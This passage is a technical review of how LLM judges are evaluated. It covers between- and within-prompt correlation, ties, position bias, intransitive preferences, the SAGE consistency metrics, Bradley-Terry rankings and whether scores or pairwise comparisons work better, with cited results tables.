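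None of these measures guarantees that the judge's verdict depends on the response. In *CRITICBENCH*, a judge could look only at the topic, flagging every response in mathematics and coding and passing everything else. Because wrong answers are more common in those two domains, it would catch 59% of the faulty responses with a false-alarm rate of 33%. Its balanced accuracy would be 63% and its F1 about 62, well above the 50.8 for guessing. Luo and colleagues prevented this in the 2023 benchmark by keeping one right and one wrong response per question and model. Without such a control, a benchmark's overall score mixes knowledge of which questions are hard with the ability to judge the answers.

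### Splitting a correlation in two

The same problem affects scores, and here one can work out exactly how much each part contributes. Write every score as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. An 8 on a prompt whose responses average 7 becomes 7 + 1. Do this for the judge's scores and for the answer key. Within each prompt the deviations add up to zero, so they can't covary with the prompt averages, and the covariance of judge and key has only two terms:

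total covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + covariance of the deviations

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = r(between) × √(B₁B₂) + r(within) × √(W₁W₂)

Here r(between) is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r(within) is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. B₁ and W₁ are the shares of the judge's variance that lie between and within prompts. B₂ and W₂ are the same shares for the key.

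A small example shows how far apart the two parts can be:

| Prompt | Key scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 6 | 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The judge gets the average for each prompt exactly right, 7 and 2, so r(between) is 1. Within each prompt it ranks the responses in reverse order, so r(within) is −1. About 90% of the variance lies between prompts and 10% within them, so the overall correlation is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, or 0.81 if the shares aren't rounded. The Spearman correlation is 0.54. A team that saw only these overall correlations might be happy with the judge, even though it would pick the worst response to both prompts.

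This judge would still be useful for finding prompts that a model handles badly, since it correctly scores the responses to B much lower than those to A.

Real benchmarks fall between this case and one in which all the variation lies within prompts. CriticEval is probably closer to the second case than most, because it includes responses chosen to be of low, medium and high quality for each prompt.

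### GPT-5 as a judge of similar responses

In the best-of-four study from the first section, Landesberg measured both parts for GPT-5. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three responses, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 saw one response at a time and gave it a whole number from 0 to 100, without an explanation.

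Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so by the formula, agreement within prompts contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about the prompt averages.

GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice, a measure Landesberg calls recovery, with a margin of error of about two points. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. If the scores had no ties and followed a normal distribution, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, which is 27% here. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from GPT-5's weak ordering of the responses, and only a little comes from ties and other irregularities.

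Five other judges scored responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation exceeded the within-prompt one every time. Landesberg adds that recovery rose with the within-prompt correlation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini are an exception, and only the overall correlation ranks all five judges in order of recovery. The difference between those two judges is small enough to be noise, so this isn't a reason to prefer the overall figure. But it suggests that a team may do no harm by using overall correlations to choose among judges, as long as it doesn't take a value such as 0.47 as a sign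 that the winner is good enough.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. A common calibration method fits a curve that maps the judge's scores onto the reference scores while preserving their order. This can correct a judge that is too lenient, and it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges. But recovery barely changed, because a curve that preserves order can't change which response comes first, except by creating or breaking ties.

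Landesberg doesn't say who or what produced the reference scores. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.87 is high enough to raise the possibility that a similar model helped produce them. A smaller test on 512 mathematics questions avoids this doubt, since each response was either right or wrong. The overall correlation in that test was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations was narrower, as one would expect, because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between questions.

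### Ties, and what comparison recovers

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of the pairs from the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. When GPT-5's scores differed, the better response got the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, but that alone can't explain so many ties. If it had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, about 5% of pairs would have tied. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 steps reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. So the main problem seems to be that GPT-5 gave similar responses the same familiar number, and a finer scale might not change that.

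The ties could mean that GPT-5 saw no difference between the responses, or that it saw one and the scores didn't express it. To find out, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two responses directly in 7,000 pairs for which it had already scored each response separately:

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Correct, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
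| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs on which GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores favoured one response. When asked to compare the two responses, GPT-5 picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart.

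The comparison prompt also instructed GPT-5 to declare a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt did not. Some of the drop in ties probably comes from this wording rather than from seeing the responses side by side. Both recovery rates are also somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to reject.

Another way to break ties is to score each response several times and take the average. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Accuracy in the main study was much lower, at 31.6%, and it isn't clear why. The small gain in accuracy from averaging is weak evidence that direct comparison does more than break ties.

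One might expect comparison to help just as much when a judge has to choose among four responses, but the evidence is mixed. On 3,741 prompts from the main study, Landesberg combined whatever comparisons were available into a ranking, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Yet almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons that four responses require. When judges did make all six, they did worse than with separate scores:

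| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main study that the two tests must differ in some way the preprint doesn't explain. Still, the samples are the closest match to how a developer would choose among four responses. In both, comparing responses used at least twice as many tokens as scoring them one at a time and gave a worse result.

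## What does comparing two responses show about a judge?

If a judge adds a few points to every response, or to every response to one prompt, its single scores will be too high, but its comparisons won't change because both responses get the same extra points. So a judge gains nothing in comparisons from knowing which prompts are hard. But preferences don't show which responses are acceptable, as the last section explained. Comparisons also introduce new factors that can influence the judge, such as distracting features of the other response and the order in which the two appear.

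### Position bias and the marking rules

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of its place in the prompt. Let p be the judge's accuracy when the better response comes first and q its accuracy when the better response comes second. If the benchmark shows each pair once and puts the better response first half the time, the judge's accuracy is (p + q)/2. Both-order scoring shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only if the judge is right both times. If the judge's two answers are independent, it gets credit for p × q of the pairs.

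| Judge | p | q | One order per pair | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Favours the first slot | 100% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A real judge's answers to the two orders aren't independent, because a pair that is hard in one order is usually hard in the other. Suppose the even-handed judge knows the answer to 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its average is still 70%, but its both-order score is 55%, because it also guesses right in both orders on a quarter of the remaining pairs. If order had no effect on its answers, the score would be 70%. The judge that favours the first slot is always right when the better response comes first, so its both-order score must equal its accuracy when the better response comes second, which is 40%.

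The two marking rules differ only in how they score a flip, meaning a pair on which the judge changes its winner when the order changes. One gives half a point for each flip, which makes the overall score exactly (p + q)/2 again, while both-order scoring gives no points. Someone who will run the judge once per pair, in random order, should use the average. Someone who will run it twice and set the flips aside should look at the remaining verdicts. The judge that favours the first slot names the same winner in both orders on only 40% of pairs, but it is right on all of them. The even-handed judge, if its answers are independent, names the same winner on 58% of pairs and is right on 84% of those.

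In the main CriticEval results of Lan and colleagues, Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama2-7B-Chat both had a both-order score of 5.33%, compared with 57.33% for GPT-4. CriticEval accepts "neither" as an answer, so a judge choosing at random among the three options would be right in both orders on one pair in nine, about 11%. Coin flips would score 25%, but that figure applies only to a judge that always picks a winner. The two small models' scores therefore suggest a heavy position bias less strongly than a comparison with 25% would imply.

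Both models still scored less than half of that, and bad luck is an unlikely reason. Nearly all the scores in the main results correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 450 (more than the 180 in the published breakdown). On that count, each model got 24 pairs right, and random choice would have given about 50. At least two habits could explain the shortfall:

- A judge with no ability that never called a tie would score 5.33% if it picked the same slot about 94% of the time.
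- A judge with no ability and no position bias would score 5.33% if it answered "neither" about 54% of the time and otherwise guessed.

Outputs that the marking program couldn't read would also lower the score. A table showing how often each judge was right twice, was wrong twice, changed its answer or called a tie would answer the question, and producing it takes no extra work.

A judge's position bias can reverse between tasks, which is a good reason not to measure it once and subtract it from all the judge's results. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing every pair in both orders. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its winner with the order, it favoured the first slot 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% of the time on the essays. Two of Mistral's Ministral models reversed in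 the same way, from 89% to 2%. The prompts for the two tasks were also very different, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal.

Swapping the order of two responses also swaps their labels in most prompts, because the first response is labeled A and the second B. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) separates position bias from a preference for a particular label, and reports no consensus in earlier research about which bias is larger. A full test of both needs four arrangements, because each response can come first or second and carry either label.

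Li and colleagues also point out that discarding flips, or counting them as ties, loses information. Suppose a judge gives the better response a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average probability still favours the better response, at 70%. Their own method uses these probabilities by fitting a curve that makes them agree as closely as possible across the swaps, with a term that keeps the curve from giving 50% every time.

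### When preferences go round in a circle

A judge can be free of position bias and still have inconsistent preferences over three or more responses. Transitivity requires that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle and don't identify a best response, so the winner of a knockout tournament would depend on which responses were paired first.

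Cycles need not come from carelessness. Here are three responses ranked on three qualities:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a judge compares responses on accuracy, clarity and detail, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on clarity and detail. The judge's preferences form a cycle even though it applied one sensible rule throughout. Scoring each response separately can't produce a cycle, because three numbers always have an order.

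### SAGE: testing judges without an answer key

Flips and cycles can be detected without knowing which response is better, so a test that counts them needs no answer key. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called SAGE. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2, an existing test of judges, and from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six responses, which form 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may call the two responses equal.

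SAGE has two measures, and lower is better for both. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two verdicts don't match. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Three responses are enough to show the difference between IPI and TOV, and they give six verdicts when each pair is judged in both orders. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in both orders has an IPI of 0. Its TOV is 2, because breaking the cycle requires reversing the verdict on one pair in both orders. A judge that consistently prefers A to B and B to C, but changes its verdict on A and C when their order is swapped, has an IPI of 1/3 and a TOV of 1.

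Feng and colleagues gave 13 judges two versions of the test. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they tend to be close in quality. These are some of the results, with a group of people for comparison:

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
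| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.87 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

According to the abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That is right for Gemini, but GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 in the results, was inconsistent on 44% of the hard pairs.

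The arithmetic in the last column suggests that SAGE's two metrics measure nearly the same thing. Every pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI. For all 13 judges, this minimum makes up at least 89% of the TOV on the hard set. Cycles and other clashes between pairs account for the rest. To save money, a team could probably run the swap test alone, although a full run of SAGE costs less than $7 by the paper's estimate.

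IPI also measures more than position bias. The judges ran at their default temperature, which leaves some randomness in the output, so some of the inconsistency would have appeared even if the order had stayed the same. IPI also counts a change from "A is better" to "equal" the same as a complete reversal.

The human figures need even more care, because they measure disagreement between people, while the model figures measure each judge's disagreement with itself. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students to judge 50 questions, and gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that no one would remember an earlier answer. Two students with different tastes would therefore give mismatched verdicts even if each was perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues take the results as evidence that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. The 33% on the hard set supports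 a narrower conclusion, that an answer key made from one person's preferences would be unreliable on pairs like these.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges contradict themselves so often because a judge's criteria change depending on which two responses it is comparing, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. This lowered IPI by 16% and TOV by 11%, which supports their explanation. But most of the inconsistency remained, so either shifting criteria are a minor cause or the written criteria were too vague to prevent the shifts. Pooling the verdicts of three different judges improved results by 2% to 15% over the best of the three. Having copies of one model debate each other usually made results worse.

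### Why consistency alone can't show validity

At least three kinds of useless judge would get a perfect 0 on both of SAGE's measures: one that always answers "equal", one that always prefers the longer response, and one that always picks the worse response.

Feng and colleagues do connect consistency to accuracy. If the true order of the six responses is a ranking, a judge with no errors would reproduce it and have a TOV of 0, so a judge with a TOV of 4 must have made at least four errors. A high TOV therefore shows that a judge makes mistakes, but a low TOV doesn't show that the judge is accurate, as the example of the judge that prefers length demonstrates.

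The empirical evidence linking consistency to accuracy is stronger than the logic alone would suggest. RewardBench 2 supplies an answer key for 599 of the questions. Across the 13 judges, the error rate on that key had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with IPI and 0.88 with TOV. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response has a superficial appeal, the correlations were about 0.8. It seems that more capable general-purpose models are both more accurate and more consistent. That makes SAGE a reasonable way to shortlist such models when no answer key exists. It would be much less safe for a judge trained to be consistent, because training could easily improve consistency without improving accuracy.

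### Do inconsistent verdicts spoil a ranking?

Brocai and Becker think this line of research makes judges look worse than they are. People often use comparisons to rank many texts or systems, and judges are least consistent on pairs of nearly equal responses, where an error does little harm to the ranking.

Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn many comparisons into a ranking. It gives each response a strength, θ, and says that response i beats response j with probability

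Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ

The stronger response wins 52.5% of the time when the gap Δ is 0.1, and 95.3% of the time when it is 3. The odds in its favour are e^Δ to 1, or about 1.1 to 1 for the close pair and 20 to 1 for the distant pair, so reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly Δ. A reversal on the close pair is unsurprising from an honest judge, but a reversal on the distant pair is strong evidence of a mistake.

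The damage to the ranking follows the same pattern. When every response meets every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the order of the win counts. One way to score this ranking is to multiply each response's wins by its true strength and add up the results, which gives a high total when the strongest responses have the most wins. A wrong verdict moves one win from the better response to the worse one, so it lowers the total by Δ, the difference in their true strengths. By this measure, an error on the distant pair does 30 times as much damage as an error on the close pair.

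Brocai and Becker checked the argument with a simulation. They created judges that all agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they disagreed on. The judges' rankings were much less accurate when the disagreements fell on distant pairs than when they fell on close ones. Agreement of 60% is low for a modern judge, though, and the differences in accuracy shrank in runs with higher agreement.

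They then turned to real texts with human ratings. CLEAR is a collection of school reading passages that teachers compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 is a collection of student essays with grades from 1 to 6. The six judges compared texts from a sample of 200 in each. In the results for CLEAR, "close" means the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in the human ratings, and "distant" means the quarter with the largest:

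| Judge | Same winner in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its winner on 78% of pairs, enough to fail most benchmarks, yet it ranked the texts nearly as well as GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma 3 12B had the second-lowest overall consistency but ranked the texts best.

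If a flip counts as a tie, none of the judges produced a measurable share of true cycles in either collection. In almost all the violations of transitivity, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is reasonable for a judge that can't detect small differences, because two small gaps can add up to one it can detect.

Across both collections, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking, compared with 0.56 for overall consistency and 0.25 for close pairs. Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too noisy to be useful for choosing a judge. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlations come from 12 results, two for each of six judges. A rough 95% interval around the 0.56 runs from about 0 to 0.86, so the true value could be high enough to be useful. The results are still a good reason to report close and distant pairs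 separately, which a benchmark can do only if its makers know how far apart the responses are.

Their judges were also small, and the texts came from schools, not language models. They concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when people use judges to rank leading models that perform almost equally well.

This reply doesn't fully justify the judges' inconsistency in SAGE either. The responses in the hard set were probably close in quality, so some uncertainty is reasonable, but SAGE lets a judge answer "equal". A judge that can't separate two responses could give that answer in both orders and pass, so a flip means that it preferred one response in at least one order.

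### Ranking models by accuracy without an answer key

If errors on individual pairs average out over many texts, they should also average out when the aim is to rank the models that wrote the responses. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* using five benchmarks with official answers, including GSM8K, the source of the razors question. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark's questions in free text. A judge without access to the official answers saw two responses at a time and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices.

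When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was the judge, the ranking from its comparisons had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy ranking on four of the five benchmarks. On those four, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The rankings agreed this closely even though both responses were correct or both were wrong in about 58% of the comparisons.

A short calculation shows why it can work. Let two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and let c be the judge's accuracy when exactly one of the two responses is correct. If the judge favours neither model on the remaining pairs, the first model's share of wins is

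½ + (a₁ − a₂)(c − ½)

Any judge with c above ½ will rank the more accurate model first if it compares enough pairs. For models with accuracies of 70% and 60%, a perfect judge gives the better one 55% of the wins, and a judge that is right 60% of the time gives it 51%. Telling 51% from an even split takes about 10,000 comparisons, while telling 55% from an even split takes about 400. A slight preference for one model's style could also easily outweigh the weaker judge's margin of one percentage point over an even split.

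The abstract claims a correlation above 0.9 without exceptions, and the paper adds that preference rankings work with weak judges. The results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, don't bear this out. Here most of the judges could answer very few of the questions themselves:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Model pairs in the wrong order, from comparisons | From single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
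| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 22% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

A random ranking would put 50% of the pairs in the wrong order, so phi-4's comparisons were only a little better than chance. For three of the four weak judges, comparisons ranked the models more accurately than labelling each response correct or incorrect, which is the claim that Remeli and Hardt can best defend. Gemma 3 27B was the exception. It labelled poorly, accepting 91% of the responses, but the few it rejected happened to come mostly from the worst models, so its labels ranked the models at least as well as its comparisons did. The test had only 11 models, so each pair in the wrong order adds almost two percentage points to the error rate.

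When both responses were right or both were wrong, the judge still tended to prefer the one from the more accurate model. Part of the reason is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps going after giving its answer, repeating itself or inventing further questions. Weaker models do this more. When Remeli and Hardt added echo to one response in such pairs, o3's preference for that response fell from 65% to 29%. They found no clear effect on pairs with one correct response.

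So the ranking was partly right because bad models also had bad output habits, such as failing to stop cleanly. That is fine for comparing models as they are, but the link between ability and these habits would break if a developer trained a weak model to stop cleanly, or trained any model to win comparisons. Remeli and Hardt tested neither case. They also note that a ranking can't detect "collective incompetence", since the top model may still be bad at the task.

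### When errors on single pairs still matter

Averaging over many comparisons helps only when the user needs an aggregate result. Someone who uses the judge to pick which of two answers a customer will receive, or the best of several attempts at a problem, relies on a single verdict that no later comparison corrects. Preference labels for training fall in between, because random errors partly cancel over a large data set but a consistent bias toward longer answers would not.

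Mistakes on close pairs matter little here too if the two responses are nearly equal in quality, because the user loses little by getting the second-best one. But two responses can look almost the same and differ greatly in value. In the razors example, a response that gives the price of two packs and one that gives the price of one pack may share nearly every word, but only one of them is right. Brocai and Becker could measure closeness because people had rated all their texts. In SAGE, the evidence that the hard responses were similar in quality came from a separate model's scores, and such a model could overlook the same small error as the judge.

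## When one judge does both, do its scores and its comparisons agree?

Testing whether a judge does better with scores or with comparisons requires giving it the same responses both ways. Otherwise, a difference in the results could come from the judge or from the test set. Landesberg's audit of GPT-5 used the same responses for both and found that comparison detected many differences that the scores missed. Other experiments had the opposite result, mainly, it seems, because they used very different pairs of responses.

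### The claim that comparison is harder

In 2024, Lan and colleagues concluded from CriticEval that comparing two responses is harder for judges than giving feedback on one. The automatically scored parts of the benchmark can't support this conclusion, because they measure feedback with a rank correlation and comparison with a both-order score. GPT-4's correlation of 63.5 and its both-order score of 57.3 are on different scales, so the lower number doesn't show that comparison is harder.

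GPT-4 also graded the text that the 13 judges in the main results wrote. Their critiques of single responses averaged 5.07 out of 10 and their written comparisons averaged 4.63, with 12 of the 13 judges graded lower on comparisons. But a written comparison has to cover two responses, so there are more faults to miss. GPT-4 also graded the critiques and the comparisons against different sets of references, which affects both averages. A judge could pick the right winner every time and still get a low grade because its comparison left out half the reasons.

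### Pairs that differ in one fault

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) provides a much closer test. It tests whether an assistant makes proper use of what a user told it earlier. In one of its 403 scenarios, a user insists on a fully online degree, but later their working hours become predictable and courses taught partly in person become acceptable. One response takes account of the change and recommends the local university, while the other still rules out everything that isn't fully online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the conversations and both responses, with instructions to keep each pair alike in accuracy, completeness and style, so the planted error should be the main difference between them.

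Five judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B) read the whole conversation and judged every pair under both protocols. For the scores, they rated each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriately it used the conversation. For the comparisons, they saw both responses, in both orders, and Liu and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the two orders. These are the pooled results, assuming that every comparison named a winner:

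| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the right response | 63.0% | 89.0% |
| Tied | 35.9% | None |
| Favoured the flawed response | 1.1% | 11.0% |

Most of comparison's 26-point lead over scoring comes from counting every tie as a mistake. If a coin toss settled the ties, the scores would be right on 81% of pairs. The scores often tied, but when they differed, they favoured the right response 98% of the time. This is a higher rate than the comparisons achieved, which gave an answer for every pair and were wrong on one in nine.

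The comparisons added information that the scores didn't provide. To reach 89.0% overall, they had to be right on at least 69% of the tied pairs, even if they were right on every pair whose scores differed. The order of the responses didn't matter much, since the judges picked the same winner in both orders on 90.5% of pairs. Counting a pair as correct only when the judge picks the right response in both orders would lower the 89% only to about 84%.

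The better protocol depends on how much a tie matters. A tie doesn't help someone who has to choose a response for a customer. Someone collecting pairs to train a model can discard the ties, and about 2% of the remaining labels from scores would be wrong. If they instead used comparisons and kept only the pairs where the judge picks the same response in both orders, about 7% of the labels would be wrong, but they would keep many more pairs.

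Neither protocol showed whether a judge had correctly identified the error. In another scenario, the user has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and the response makes too little use of the conversation by recommending a gym's nutrition station without mentioning the allergy. Liu and colleagues tested whether judges could identify such errors by having them label single responses as right, as making too little use of what the user had said, or as making too much. Judges labelled 26.6% of the "too little" responses as "too much". A judge that does this has detected a problem, but following its label would make the response worse. Two people who did the same task on a smaller sample each recognised 94.4% of these errors, compared with 63.9% for the best judge with published results. A judge that confuses the two errors could still prefer the right response and give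 it the higher score.

Seeing both responses probably makes the error easier to find. In the razors example, one response charges for one pack and the other charges for two, and this difference draws attention to the free pack. A judge that sees only one response has to think of the free pack unprompted. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that 89% accuracy in comparisons doesn't mean that judges can assess a response on its own. The 89% figure may also overstate how well comparison works elsewhere, because two real responses usually differ in many ways. The results pool five judges, so they don't show whether the gap between the protocols is smaller for the stronger ones.

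### Would another judge find the same differences?

Someone comparing whole models needs the results to hold up when a different judge does the marking. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Leaving out repeated runs, the calculation for n questions and k judges is

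reliability = S / (S + I/n + J/k + R/nk)

S is the variance due to real differences between the models. I measures how much those differences change from question to question, and J measures how much they change from judge to judge. R is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that the observed differences between models contain no error, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8.

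Adding questions shrinks every error term except J/k. If a judge happens to like one model's style, it will probably like that style on the thousandth question too. With one judge, then, reliability can't rise above S / (S + J), however many questions there are. Anand calls this limit the ceiling and estimated it for both protocols:

| Protocol and questions | Judges in the analysis | Ceiling for one judge |
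|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 5, MT-Bench | Nine, including weak and old ones | 0.60 |
| Scores from 0 to 5, MT-Bench | Six current ones | 0.80 |
| Scores from 0 to 5, three other sets | Six current ones | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Comparisons with a fixed baseline, both orders | Four | 0.99 |
| The same comparisons, newer models only | Four | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The comparisons do better, but the protocol isn't the only thing that differed. The scores covered 42 systems on the public question sets (14 models with three prompts each), while the comparisons covered 11 with complete data and used fewer judges. Those 11 ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and such a wide range in ability makes S large. The low end of the margin of error for comparisons is 0.93 for all models and 0.82 for the newer ones. Both are above the range of ceilings for scores that Anand quotes, 0.60 to 0.80, but the other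 results for current judges include four ceilings, three of them above 0.82. Anand's claim that comparisons exceed every ceiling even at the low end is therefore wrong for the newer models.

Changing the scoring prompt also made a large difference. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some subjects, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 with the same questions, models and judges. It isn't clear which of the three changes was responsible, but some of the apparent weakness of scoring may come from the general rubric.

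Averaging several judges raises the ceiling because it divides J by the number of judges. Three judges would raise the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.60 to 0.82. Anand calculates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges, and recommends spending money on judges before questions. But it takes that many mainly because 30 questions are too few. If we put the paper's own variances into the formula with MT-Bench's full 80 questions, about five judges are enough.

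Comparison also introduces an order effect. Models won 8.6 percentage points more often when their responses came first, and the effect varied a good deal between models, reaching 25 points for one. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and the median was 7.0 points. An evaluation that always puts the new model first could therefore produce a typical improvement from position bias alone.

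Showing both orders removes this bias, but small improvements are still hard to detect. With one judge, two models' win rates would have to differ by about 19 points on 30 questions, or about 10 points on 500, to stand out from chance. The ceiling of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean one judge can separate two models of nearly equal ability.

High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though. When Anand tested scores on summaries that experts had rated, using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and ten articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

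### Responses that look better than they are

The case against comparison rests on pairs in which the worse response has some superficial appeal. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, gave the same judges two sets of pairs. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. For ordinary pairs they used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. These are the shares of pairs on which each judge agreed with people:

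| Judge | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, comparisons | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

All four judges were more accurate with scores on the misleading pairs and with comparisons on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the bad responses must have led it to favor them. The advantage of scores on LLMBar shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and those 2 points are only about six pairs. A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, isn't in the table because the paper reports its accuracy in comparisons as 49% in one place and 61% in another. The second figure would match the accuracy of its scores.

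Jeong and colleagues produced the scores differently on the two benchmarks. On MT-Bench they used the whole number that the judge gave. On LLMBar they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each, which gives fractions and very few ties. Scoring did better than comparison on LLMBar, where the scores were finer, and worse on MT-Bench. MT-Bench allows ties, but two equal scores still count as wrong when people preferred one response, so the whole-number scores may explain part of comparison's advantage there.

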